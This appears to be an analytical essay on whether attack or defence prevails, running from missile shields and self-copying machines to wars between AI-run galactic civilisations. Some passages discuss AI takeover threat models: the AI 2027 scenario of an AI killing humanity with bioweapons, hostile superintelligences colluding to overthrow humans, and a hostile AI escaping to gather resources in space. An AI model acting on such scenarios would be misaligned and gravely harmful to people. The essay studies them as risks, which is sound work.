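A defence can work and still cost too much to be worth building. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, proposed that the United States deploy missile defences only if adding to them would cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome the addition. Nitze's criterion compares marginal costs rather than total costs. If a defence fails this test, the attacker can keep offsetting each addition for less than the defender spent on it.

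Defence is hard for space-based interceptors, which are satellites that would ram a missile while its rocket is still burning, before it can release decoys. Because the satellites keep circling the Earth, most of them are too far from the launch site at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many must be in orbit to keep enough within reach.

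An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time left after the defender has detected the missile launch and released the interceptor. A Soviet-era SS-18 missile burns for about 260 seconds. An interceptor that leaves its satellite 45 seconds after the missile's launch therefore has 215 seconds, and at 4 kilometres per second it can reach 860 kilometres. Dividing the Earth's surface by the area of a circle with that radius gives about 220 satellites in orbit for each one in range. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that an adversary could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. The reach then falls to 220 kilometres, and the defender needs about 3,350 satellites for each one in range. The attacker causes this fifteenfold increase by redesigning its rocket, though the new rocket carries a lighter payload.

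Stein and colleagues use a more careful version of this calculation, which leaves out latitudes the constellation needn't cover. It comes from the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who concluded in 1990 that space-based interceptors would pass a test like Nitze's. But Canavan and Teller gave the defence about 600 seconds to intercept an SS-18. Stein and colleagues put the missile's burn time at 245 to 264 seconds, and allow at most another 100 seconds before most of the warheads have separated.

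The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one liquid-fuelled North Korean missile would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten launched together would take about 4,000. For ten faster-burning solid-fuelled missiles, the number rises to 16,000, or 36,000 if the defender wants 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Another missile would cost the attacker about $20 million, and the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. Launch prices have fallen steeply, which could cut the cost of the satellites by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave the defender spending about 100 times as much as the attacker, far from meeting Nitze's criterion.

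Recent estimates for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, lead to a similar conclusion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with broadly the capabilities he asked for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Acquisition would account for just over $1 trillion of this, and about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost would be for space-based interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the 7,800 interceptors in the estimate could engage only ten targets at once. That comes to 780 interceptors, and roughly $70 billion, for each missile in a simultaneous launch.

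The programme's director expects to spend far less, $185 billion over ten years (The Fiscal Times, *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion*, 2026). The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different systems, since the administration has published little about its design. Without the space-based interceptors, the Congressional Budget Office's figure would fall to $448 billion, and the director has told lawmakers he won't put them into production if they prove unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). The budget office says even the full $1.2 trillion system could not completely counter a large Russian or Chinese attack (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

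Two superintelligent minds wouldn't pay American prices, and the ratio looks less extreme when measured by mass. The American Physical Society puts the constellation needed to stop one solid-fuelled missile at about 1,000 tonnes. The American Minuteman III, a solid-fuelled ICBM, weighs about 36 tonnes. A defender that already had factories in orbit might therefore need about 28 times the attacker's mass, rather than 1,000 times the attacker's money. It would still be at a disadvantage, because its interceptors must be spread around the planet while the missiles can all leave from one place.

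### Machines that copy themselves

Unlike missiles, weapons that copy themselves would not all have to be built in a factory. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, one machine would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. If such machines could copy themselves using ordinary matter, an attacker would need to deliver only one. As a defence, Drexler proposed the active shield, which Miller and his co-authors later adopted.

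An active shield needs time to respond, and in 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much warning it might get. He assumed that the machines would spend about 100 million joules on every kilogram of living matter they converted. Consuming the whole biosphere would release about the same total heat at any speed, so faster machines would give off heat at a higher rate and be easier to notice. Freitas found that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius, near the threshold for prompt detection, would need around 20 months to finish. He recommended that satellites continuously watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots.

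The calculation makes a sudden, invisible end to the biosphere much less plausible, but a defender might still not get useful warning, because machines that multiply by doubling release most of their heat near the end. With Drexler's doubling time, a sensor that detects the machines at 1 per cent of their final number gives less than two hours' notice. One that detects them at a billionth gives about eight hours, so the defender needs very good sensors and enough defensive machines already in place.

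An equal opponent could also build its machines inside its own territory instead of growing them in the wild. Their heat would look like that of any other factory, and it could release them everywhere at once. Freitas's argument works best against an attacker who starts small and has nowhere to hide. If two minds had divided a planet between them, each could hide its machines in its own half unless it let the other inspect it.

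### Engineered disease and the question of equal tools

Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attack with today's tools. The most detailed argument that this could change comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and advocates defensive acceleration. His July 2025 essay criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published that April. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, an AI called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with a dozen slow-acting biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones.

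Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker very advanced technology while everyone else's defences barely change. For example, AIs in the scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors.

He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, and that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of three. A modest boost to immune systems might add a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. Devices that continuously read genetic sequences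 in the environment could also reveal a quiet weapon before its trigger arrived.

These factors multiply only if the measures work independently, and an attacker could design a germ to evade them or release it in thousands of places. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a strong position, though he doesn't claim that humans would win cleanly. He adds three conditions: local authorities outside the attacker's control must run physical security, and the attacker must be unable to disable their defences by hacking or to persuade people that they need no defences.

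Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He suspects that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario, and he agrees that a friendly rival superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including a biological one. But he objects that no such rival would exist, because the leading companies would merge or squeeze out their competitors, and the AIs building the defences would belong to the attacker's coalition. Those AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover.

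He also thinks that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Protecting the population from germs wouldn't win the war. He writes that France might secure its power grid against hacking and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

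Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, doubts that a six-month lag is decisive, because building enough physical infrastructure takes years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this would be a long attack time, which makes the lag less important. Lukas Finnveden raises the separate problem that several superintelligences, if all are hostile to humans, may cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they win. Davidson answers that one of them might instead betray the others to the humans for a reward.

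Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about what defence should look like. Buterin prefers making everyone harder to hurt ("armor the sheep") to hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

But they mainly disagree about whether the defenders will have comparable AI. Buterin writes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and Kokotajlo grants that a comparable friendly AI could foil particular attacks. Buterin's side of the argument is more relevant to two minds that are assumed to be equal. The threat to a mind made of machines would be organisms or tiny machines that attack its chips and power lines, not diseases like measles, and it could replace those parts faster than people can replace their lungs.

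### Earth orbit

Writers on military space operations disagree about who has the advantage in orbit. The case for attack starts with the energy argument, since at orbital speed even a small fragment can wreck a satellite. Satellites are also light and fragile, follow predictable paths, and have nothing to hide behind. According to the American Physical Society, space-based interceptors built to stop missiles would make powerful anti-satellite weapons and could perhaps reach every satellite, including those in the highest commonly used orbits. A rival might therefore attack a constellation of these interceptors while its owner was still launching it.

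Others reply that large constellations favour defence. The Starlink communications network has more than 10,000 satellites. Its planned cost was about $10 billion for 12,000 satellites, or roughly $830,000 each. If an anti-satellite missile cost $20 million, about as much as an ICBM, destroying satellites one by one would cost 24 times what their owner paid for them. But the attacker may have cheaper methods, such as a laser that can fire repeatedly or a nuclear explosion in space, which could damage many satellites at once.

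Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on what the constellation is for. A communications network with 10,000 satellites can lose 500 and keep working, but a missile shield can fail because of one local gap. The American Physical Society calculates that the satellites' motion would refill such a gap in about 200 seconds, while North Korea's solid-fuelled missile finishes burning in about 170. An attacker could therefore destroy only the few interceptors above its launch site, out of thousands, and fire through the gap.

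### A rival with the rest of the solar system

A hostile AI might escape and gather resources elsewhere in the solar system, while the people in charge of a defensive AI keep it on Earth because their laws forbid settling space or they consider it too risky. The hostile AI could then build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid into the planet. A defender confined to Earth might be unable to stop either.

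The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so a mind that collected 1 per cent of the Sun's output would have over 20 million times the Earth's share. This suggests that a defender must at least control enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. If an undiscovered technology could decide the conflict, the defender must also know enough to beat any weapon based on technology it has not discovered.

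One objection is that the giant laser would be a very easy target. A thin structure thousands of kilometres wide takes a lot of resources to build, and a projectile from Earth that takes far fewer might tear it apart. The defender could therefore hold the advantage until the attacker had gathered far more resources. But the attacker could build the laser farther away, where it would have more time to spot projectiles and shoot them down.

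The defender also has a chance against an asteroid if it sees it early. Pushing the asteroid off course by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, takes a change in speed of roughly 0.2 metres per second if the defender acts a year before impact, and about 74 metres per second if it acts a day before. These figures ignore gravity and an attacker who keeps correcting the asteroid's course, but they show how much the defender gains by watching a large region of space.

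The argument is strong against a defender that refuses to expand, but it doesn't show that attack beats defence between equals, because an equal mind could collect sunlight and asteroids too. It also means that neither mind can safely let the other have the rest of the solar system, so two minds that are equal on Earth may race to expand into space.

### What a defender of equal ability can do

Hardening works best deep underground and does little to protect anything on the surface or in orbit. Even when the two minds are equally capable, each can release far more energy than any exposed machine can absorb. A defender should therefore expect to lose anything that an attacker can see and reach without interference.

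Dispersal is the better reply to the many-targets premise, and it works better if the defender also hides. If a mind runs in ten tunnels out of 1,000 that look the same, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to destroy all 1,000. The defender is using the trick that attackers use against missile defences when they hide a warhead among decoy balloons. An equally clever attacker will look for waste heat, traffic and power lines, so the empty tunnels have to imitate those too. But an attack that covers the whole planet would threaten every tunnel at once, and the mind would then need copies elsewhere.

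More intelligence helps only partly with early detection. A superintelligent defender could do without the 30 seconds that human commanders might want to make a decision, which would cut the constellation in the American Physical Society's example from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000. But it would still have to wait about 30 seconds, by the same estimate, for a solid-fuelled missile to climb above the clouds, where satellites can detect it. Interceptors would then need time to reach the missile, however quickly the defender launched them. Against a laser there may be no warning at all, since the beam arrives as soon as any light that could reveal it. The premise that the defender gets little warning therefore still holds in a weaker form, and it applies most strongly to small, nearby targets that cannot move.

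The premise that one success may be enough is the weakest when the two sides are equally matched. To eliminate a dispersed opponent, the attacker has to find and destroy every copy that could rebuild and every weapon that could strike back. If the victim has 1,000 hidden weapons and the first strike destroys 99 per cent of them, ten remain. Whether those ten are enough to deter an attack depends on how much of the attacker they could reach, which may be little if the attacker is just as widely dispersed.

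## Why defence may win across interstellar and intergalactic distances

Distance removes much of what helps an attacker at short range. A defender has no time to escape a missile that arrives within half an hour, but it can move if the weapon takes thousands of years to arrive. The attacker also has to aim using information that is thousands of years old.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a war between two civilisations run by mature AI, one controlling the Milky Way and the other controlling Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each could use the energy of every star in its galaxy, and neither could break the known laws of physics. Millidge concluded that defence has a fairly strong advantage as long as the defender has prepared. The attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain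 from the ruins. He discussed software only in a footnote, where he said he expected defence to win there too.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026 and agreed with it. Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist, and some of the numbers that both men give are wrong. The conclusion still holds with the corrected numbers, but the case against lasers is stronger than the case against projectiles.

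### Lasers

A mature civilisation might surround each of its stars with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the star's light, and use the energy to power lasers. The space between galaxies is so empty that a beam would lose almost no energy on the way. As at short range, the defender would get no warning.

Millidge assumes that the attacker can focus 10³⁵ watts on one spot. Scattering the Earth against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Wiblin gives "a few microseconds" despite having just noted that the energy is a thousandth of what the beam delivers each second. The combined starlight of a large galaxy is closer to 10³⁷ watts, though, and a beam that strong would take only the 10 microseconds that Millidge gives.

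Millidge's figure for the width of the laser, thousands of kilometres, needs a bigger correction. Every beam spreads as it travels, and a wider transmitter spreads it less. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016), a paper on how far away astronomers could detect another civilisation's lasers, uses a beam angle of 2λ/d, where λ is the wavelength and d the width of the transmitter. At a distance L the spot is therefore 2λL/d wide. With near-infrared light, at a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, the transmitter must be about 1.6 × 10¹¹ metres wide to match the spot to a target 300 kilometres across in a galaxy 2.4 × 10²² metres away. That is slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A transmitter 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot nearly 10 million kilometres across.

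Two other figures support the larger size. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) calculates that a 10-kilometre laser array in Andromeda would light up a spot at the Earth about ten times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance. Shrinking that spot to 300 kilometres would take an array 5 million times as wide, or 5 × 10¹⁰ metres. Millidge himself estimates that a telescope array would have to be 100 Earth–Sun distances across to pick out a one-kilometre object in Andromeda. The same optics apply to lasers, so an array producing a 300-kilometre spot would need to be only one three-hundredth as wide, which is again about 5 × 10¹⁰ metres.

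An anonymous online critique of Millidge, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies the mistake but overcorrects it. It specifies a transmitter 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres wide, which would focus the beam to between 50 and 500 metres.

The correction makes the weapon harder to build but doesn't rule it out. A Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit is 3 × 10¹¹ metres across, which is wide enough if its owner can align one whole side to within a fraction of a micrometre. Even with a wider beam, the attacker could destroy a planet. If it spread 10³⁷ watts over a disc as wide as the Earth's orbit, the Earth would receive enough energy to break apart within a few hours. To keep the Earth inside that disc, the attacker would have to predict the Sun's sideways speed to about a millimetre per second, which seems feasible for a mind with millions of years of observations.

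Another objection in the critique is that lasers spread across a galaxy cannot synchronise during a battle, because signals take tens of thousands of years to cross it. This delay rules out sudden changes of target, but the lasers could still follow a firing schedule that had reached every star 100,000 years earlier. The beams also don't have to work as one instrument if each Dyson sphere can focus its own.

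### Hitting something that has moved

Light lag, the delay before anyone can see an event, protects a target because no signal travels faster than light. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it is aiming with information that will be 5 million years out of date when the beam hits.

Suppose the target is a habitat, here any free-flying structure that holds computers and factories. The attacker knows the habitat's path except for a sideways drift of up to 1 kilometre per second, which an ordinary rocket could produce. After 5 million years the habitat may be anywhere in a disc about 17 light-years in radius. If the attacker spreads its galaxy's entire 10³⁷ watts over that disc, each square metre receives about 130 watts, a tenth of sunlight at the Earth, which would barely warm the habitat.

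If the habitat drifts so little that the attacker can predict its speed to within 1 metre per second, the disc shrinks to about 1,000 Earth–Sun distances in radius. Each square metre then receives 130 million watts, which would melt any known solid.

An attacker could also keep the beam narrow and sweep it across the disc, destroying each patch before it can shed the heat. Millidge says this would use up the energy budget, and we can estimate how fast. At 60 million joules per kilogram, a wall with 10 tonnes of carbon behind each square metre absorbs 6 × 10¹¹ joules per square metre before it fails. Sweeping the whole 17-light-year disc at that dose would take the attacking galaxy's entire energy output for about 150 years. Sweeping the entire face of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across would take 1.3 billion years.

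The sweep would also destroy everything else in its path, so a defender should keep its habitats far apart. Armour matters too, because with walls a hundredth as thick, the attacker could sweep the whole galaxy in 13 million years, which is not absurdly long for a war in which a single exchange of fire takes 5 million. The defender's advantage against lasers is therefore very large, but it is relative in the sense used earlier, and it depends on the resources the defender puts into moving and armour.

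Anders Sandberg, who studied long-range futures at Oxford University, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the less an attacker knows about where its target is, the more energy it must use. Someone who knows exactly where you are can aim a laser at your heart, while someone with only a rough idea has to blow up the neighbourhood.

### Projectiles that can steer

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light and destroys by impact alone. It avoids the problem of old information because it can carry sensors, survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight and steer towards a particular habitat. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

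The defender gets some warning because the projectile is slower than light. Suppose the projectile has speed v and is at distance d when it gives off the light that reveals it. The light arrives after a time d/c and the projectile after d/v, so the warning time is d/v − d/c = (d/c)(c/v − 1).

| Speed | Seen at launch in Andromeda | Seen 10 light-years away | Seen one light-day away | Seen one light-hour away |
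|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2.5 million years | 10 years | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.9c | 280,000 years | 1.1 years | 2.7 hours | 400 seconds |
| 0.99c | 25,000 years | 37 days | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 0.999c | 2,500 years | 3.7 days | 86 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin give the defender 250,000 years of warning against a projectile at 0.9c. That figure is roughly right, but it applies only if the defender sees the launch. Millidge concedes that the attacker could hide launches among the ordinary activity of a galaxy full of industry. The warning can then fall to a few minutes.

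A projectile at 0.99c gives the defender an eleventh of the warning that one at 0.9c does, and needs less than five times the energy. Dust may limit the speed. At 0.9c, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT, and such collisions are Sandberg's main worry about fast travel between stars. Millidge suggests that a defender could spread clouds of dust along the likely approaches, which would damage incoming projectiles and make them easier to see.

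Astronomers have studied how to spot very fast objects, with alien spacecraft in mind. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, proposed looking for light whose colour has shifted because it bounced off something moving close to the speed of light. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes how a fast craft would scatter the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) calculates how large and fast a craft must be for a telescope to notice its glow when gas and radiation heat it.

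The disc of a galaxy contains roughly one atom per cubic centimetre, and at 0.9c those atoms would deliver about 120,000 watts to each square metre of a projectile's front, enough to make a large projectile glow red-hot. Between galaxies the gas is at least 100,000 times thinner, so the same projectile would stay cold for most of its journey. A projectile only a few centimetres thick might stay fairly cool even after entering the defender's galaxy, because most particles at that speed would pass straight through it. So the defender probably can't count on seeing small projectiles until they are inside its galaxy, and perhaps not until they are close.

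### Whether deflection is cheap

Millidge and Wiblin argue that the defender only has to deflect a projectile, not destroy it, because space is so empty that a small push will make it miss everything. Lasers powered by the defender's Dyson spheres could boil material off one side of the projectile, pushing it the other way, and burn out its sensors so that it can't correct its course.

The earlier a defender sees a projectile, the less it has to push it off course. Suppose the projectile moves at 0.9c and the defender wants it to miss by 100 kilometres. If the defender first sees it by light that left it 10 light-years away, the defender has 1.1 years' warning. A laser pulse fired at once reaches the projectile with a little over half of that time left, so changing its sideways speed by about 5 millimetres per second is enough. If the light left it only one light-hour away, the pulse arrives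 with 210 seconds left, and the change must be about 475 metres per second.

Even the harder push takes little energy compared with the launch when the projectile is large. Pushing a billion-kilogram projectile with light pressure alone, which is very inefficient, takes about 3 × 10²⁰ joules, while the attacker used more than 300,000 times as much to launch it. The critique puts the energy needed for deflection at about 10²⁰ joules and treats this as a problem for Millidge, but that is only about a millionth of the projectile's energy. It also gives the defender 4,000 seconds to respond, the time the projectile takes to cross a light-hour, but the defender can't see the projectile for the first 3,600 seconds and so has only 400.

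Small projectiles are a more serious problem. A laser with a mirror one kilometre wide makes a spot about 110 metres across where the pulse meets the projectile, 57 million kilometres away. A one-kilogram projectile 10 centimetres wide intercepts less than a millionth of the light, so pushing it aside with light alone would take about four times the projectile's own energy. A mirror 100 kilometres wide would reduce the energy needed to less than a thousandth of the projectile's, and boiling material off the projectile would give thousands of times more push per joule.

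The projectile can also dodge, and light lag protects it just as it protects a habitat. The defender's first pulse arrives about 3,800 seconds after the light used to aim it left the projectile. If the projectile can accelerate sideways at one metre per second squared, it may by then be 7,000 kilometres from where the defender expected it. Millidge replies that a projectile has little fuel for dodging, while the defender's lasers can fire indefinitely. That helps the defender over a long approach, but a projectile could save its fuel for the last hour.

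A better defence is to put sensors and lasers far out, so that some are always close to the projectile's path and can aim using recent information. A screen one light-day from a group of habitats would need about 30 billion outposts to have one within about a light-second of any point where a projectile might cross. If each outpost weighs a tonne, together they weigh about as much as an asteroid 3 kilometres wide, which a mind that owns even one planetary system could easily supply.

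But the attacker also has vast resources. One star like the Sun produces enough energy in a year to launch about 10¹⁷ one-kilogram projectiles at 0.9c, and the attacker could concentrate huge numbers of them on one thinly defended part of the screen. Deflecting each projectile takes few resources if the defender tracks it well, but if the defender tracks it badly, it may use more resources than the attacker did. Millidge's claim that deflection takes few resources therefore depends on his other claim, that the defender will see what is coming, and he doesn't regard that as guaranteed.

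### Ships that have to stop

A projectile can destroy a habitat, but an attacker that wants the defender's matter and energy must eventually send machines that arrive intact. These machines have to slow down without the defender's help.

Wiblin says the equipment for slowing down adds "basically the same amount again" to the load. That estimate is far too low for a rocket. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram that arrives takes about 240 kilograms of fuel to brake from 0.5c, and about 2.5 million kilograms to brake from 0.9c. A braking rocket also points its exhaust at the defenders it is trying to surprise, and Millidge expects the burn to last thousands of years.

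A ship can brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas in space, or a light sail, which uses the pressure of starlight. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) mentions that starlight could slow a ship near small stars, and that radiation might reveal a magnetic sail. The critique faults Millidge for relying on the rocket calculation, but he does consider magnetic sails and argues that the drag would still make the ship visible.

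A larger invading ship is easier to see as it slows down. If a 1,000-tonne ship sheds its energy evenly over 1,000 years as it slows from 0.9c, it gives off nearly 4 trillion watts, about a fifth of the power that humanity uses. A one-kilogram probe would give off nearly 4 million watts, about as much as a large wind turbine produces, and would be much harder to find among the stars of a galaxy. Millidge expects invaders to look more like the probe. They would get through a damaged part of the sensor network, copy themselves using the wreckage of the defender's machines and build their own lasers. The war would then continue inside the defender's galaxy, with light lags of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions.

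The defender can watch its whole territory for unexplained heat and destroy any such colony while it is small. This should be easy in peacetime, because the defender has factories nearby and the invaders start with almost nothing. It gets harder if the attacker keeps destroying the sensors.

Wiblin infers that each galaxy will probably stay with whoever settled it first, since a mind can gain more by developing its own galaxy than by invading another. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes a similar argument about star systems. It adds that the Sun probably produces enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond, so the period that decides who holds them might be short and come early.

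### Reserves, and the price of dispersal

Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart and stores their hydrogen as fuel in billions of habitats, whose orbits it changes at random every few thousand years. From outside, it looks like a faint, even haze. It keeps copies of its minds in many places. It also keeps spare factories and weapons on obscure orbits, switched off and giving off almost no heat, so that it can rebuild and retaliate after a first strike.

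The critique is right that spreading machines out doesn't reduce their total waste heat, so a galaxy-wide civilisation could not hide its existence. But the attacker can tell from the heat only where a habitat was 2.5 million years ago, and the defence depends on the habitat having moved since.

One of Millidge's suggestions fails. He proposes that a defender could shelter important machines behind the giant black hole at the centre of its galaxy. As the critique explains, a black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and concentrates it on the line directly behind it. An attacker could aim just past the edge of the hole, and gravity would focus the beam on the shelter.

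A more damaging objection to the whole scheme is that the most efficient structures may be unable to dodge. If a Dyson sphere captures energy much better than scattered habitats do, a defender that gives up Dyson spheres loses energy every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Millidge suggests that the defender keep some fixed structures and treat them as expendable. That works if the defender can do without them, but a rival that never dispersed would gather more energy in the meantime.

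Stars can also be moved, though slowly. A huge mirror on one side of the Sun would reflect light in one direction and act as a very weak engine, shifting the Sun by roughly half a light-year over 5 million years. An attacker that knew only how far the star could have moved would have to spread its beam over the whole range of possible positions. Even with its entire galaxy's output, it could deliver only about 150 times normal sunlight. That would still wreck most machines, but attacking a single star this way would take the output of every star the attacker owned.

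Dispersal also slows thought. A signal takes about 7 milliseconds to cross a computer 1,000 kilometres wide and return, but two years to do the same in a mind spread over a light-year. Many small, fast minds could work in parallel, but a problem that needs one large, tightly connected mind would force the defender to build a dense, attractive target. Millidge regards this trade-off between safety and speed of thought as lasting. The defender can't avoid it by staying concentrated until war comes and then scattering, because a laser attack gives no warning.

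Preparation also takes a long time. Lifting all of the Sun's matter out of its gravity would take at least 3 × 10⁴¹ joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 25 million years. Fusing the hydrogen could yield more than a thousand times as much, so the process would eventually produce more energy than it used. But a civilisation that has only just settled its galaxy will be living around stars with predictable paths, so it may be an easy target for millions of years.

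A young civilisation on a single planet is more exposed still. A distant attacker could predict the Earth's orbit, but Wiblin suggests that humans could place backups on random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. He considers an attack before then very unlikely, since nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years. This is only moderately reassuring, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. An attack from Andromeda in response to human civilisation could not arrive for about 5 million years, because anyone there now sees the Earth as it was before *Homo sapiens* existed.

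### Closer neighbours

Millidge thinks the balance is much more even between neighbouring stars, or between factions that have divided a galaxy, though he still gives defence a small advantage. Sandberg also expects the balance to change with distance. In Earth orbit everything is close and moves fast, so attack is very dangerous. Someone on Mars would have months to dodge a missile from Earth. Once civilisations can travel well between stars, neighbouring systems may come within easy reach and war may become practical again. At galactic distances, though, a conflict might take too long to set up. He offers this picture tentatively, and it depends partly on physics nobody has worked out.

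The table uses the earlier laser example to show how much distance matters. It again assumes a habitat with an unknown drift of up to 1 kilometre per second. The last column gives the power needed to put 100 million watts on every square metre where the habitat might be, enough to melt it wherever it is.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information | Radius to cover | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
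| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | a millionth of the Sun's output |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 4 Earth–Sun distances | 330,000 Suns |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 420 Earth–Sun distances | 3 billion Suns |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 17 light-years | 800,000 galaxies |

With lasers, the attacker wins easily inside a planetary system, even against a target that keeps moving. If two minds own one star each and are 10 light-years apart, the attacker has only 1/330,000 of the power it needs, a shortfall not very different from that between two galaxies. So Millidge's view that offence and defence are closely balanced between neighbouring stars looks too pessimistic about defence, at least for lasers.

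His argument is stronger for a divided galaxy. A mind that owned half the Milky Way couldn't use all its stars against a target near the border, because news of the target's position would take tens of thousands of years to reach the farthest ones. But its stars within 1,000 light-years of the target would together shine as brightly as a few million Suns. That is about a thousandth of the requirement in the table, so the defender still has the advantage, but by a much smaller margin.

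*Colder Wars*, an essay by the writer Gwern, makes the best-known case for attack over these distances. He compares interstellar war with the early Cold War and argues that every feature that made a nuclear first strike tempting is stronger in space. An attack can come from any direction and destroy a world, nothing can stop it, and the victim may see it too late to respond. An attacker could push a comet or a small moon towards an enemy planet at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If the defender blew up a billion tonnes of incoming ice, the same mass of fragments would still be heading for the planet.

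That last point holds only if the explosion happens late. If it happens a year before impact and throws the pieces outwards at 100 metres per second, they will spread over a disc about 3 million kilometres in radius by the time they reach the Earth, and only a few millionths of them will hit it.

Gwern accepts that a planet would beat any plausible fleet, since it can carry larger lasers than a ship and has deeper armour and oceans to absorb heat. But an asteroid can carry its own lasers, which only have to keep the defender busy until the asteroid arrives. He says it isn't clear which side would win, and then assumes the worst case.

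Sandberg replies that such a weapon needs a target whose position the attacker can predict. A planet's position is predictable, but a habitat that has moved 100 metres may escape altogether, and a freely manoeuvring spacecraft is even harder to hit. This reply is weaker against a weapon that steers. Gwern suggests fitting the asteroid with small motors to correct small errors in the target's predicted position, and Sandberg grants that someone who could guide a missile all the way to its target would be dangerous.

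Slow asteroids are poor weapons for a related reason. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a paper on whether technology for diverting asteroids could be used as a weapon, argues that it is harder to steer an asteroid into the Earth than away from it. The attacker has to hit one small target, while the defender only needs the asteroid to miss.

Gwern also doubts that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace. A nuclear weapon leaves traces that reveal who made it, but an attacker could throw a comet from the victim's own outer system, or from a third party's, without leaving any evidence of its identity. With only two minds, the victim knows who attacked, but with three or more it might retaliate against an innocent neighbour. Dispersal would protect the victim even if it couldn't identify the attacker.

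### Equal minds and known physics

Contrary to the critique, Millidge's assumption of two equal civilisations limits his result but doesn't make it circular, because equal opponents can still have weapons that favour attack. If the civilisations were unequal, an attacker with 100 galaxies could put about 13,000 watts on each square metre of the 17-light-year disc, or ten times normal sunlight. The habitat could probably survive that with good cooling. But if the attacker can launch 100 times as many projectiles while the defender's screen stays the same size, the screen may well fail.

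Unknown weapons are harder to allow for. Millidge excludes wormholes and faster-than-light travel, and says that the outcome is unpredictable if either is possible. Both would remove the light lag that gives the defender most of its advantage. An attacker could land one small probe carrying the end of a wormhole and bring an army through it, although the defender could move its own forces in the same way.

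Sandberg says he hasn't worked out what the ultimate missile would be, even within known physics. Dispersal protects against weapons that have to find their targets, but it would not help against something that spread by itself from wherever it started, as vacuum decay would, if that is possible at all.

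## Whether physics allows an unbeatable defence or an unbeatable attack

Distance and dodging increase the resources an attack needs, but an attacker with enough galaxies could still supply them. The best candidate for an absolute defensive advantage, guaranteed by a law of nature, is the speed of light combined with the expansion of space. Attackers' best candidate is a chain reaction in empty space itself, though nobody knows whether that is possible.

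### Cosmic expansion

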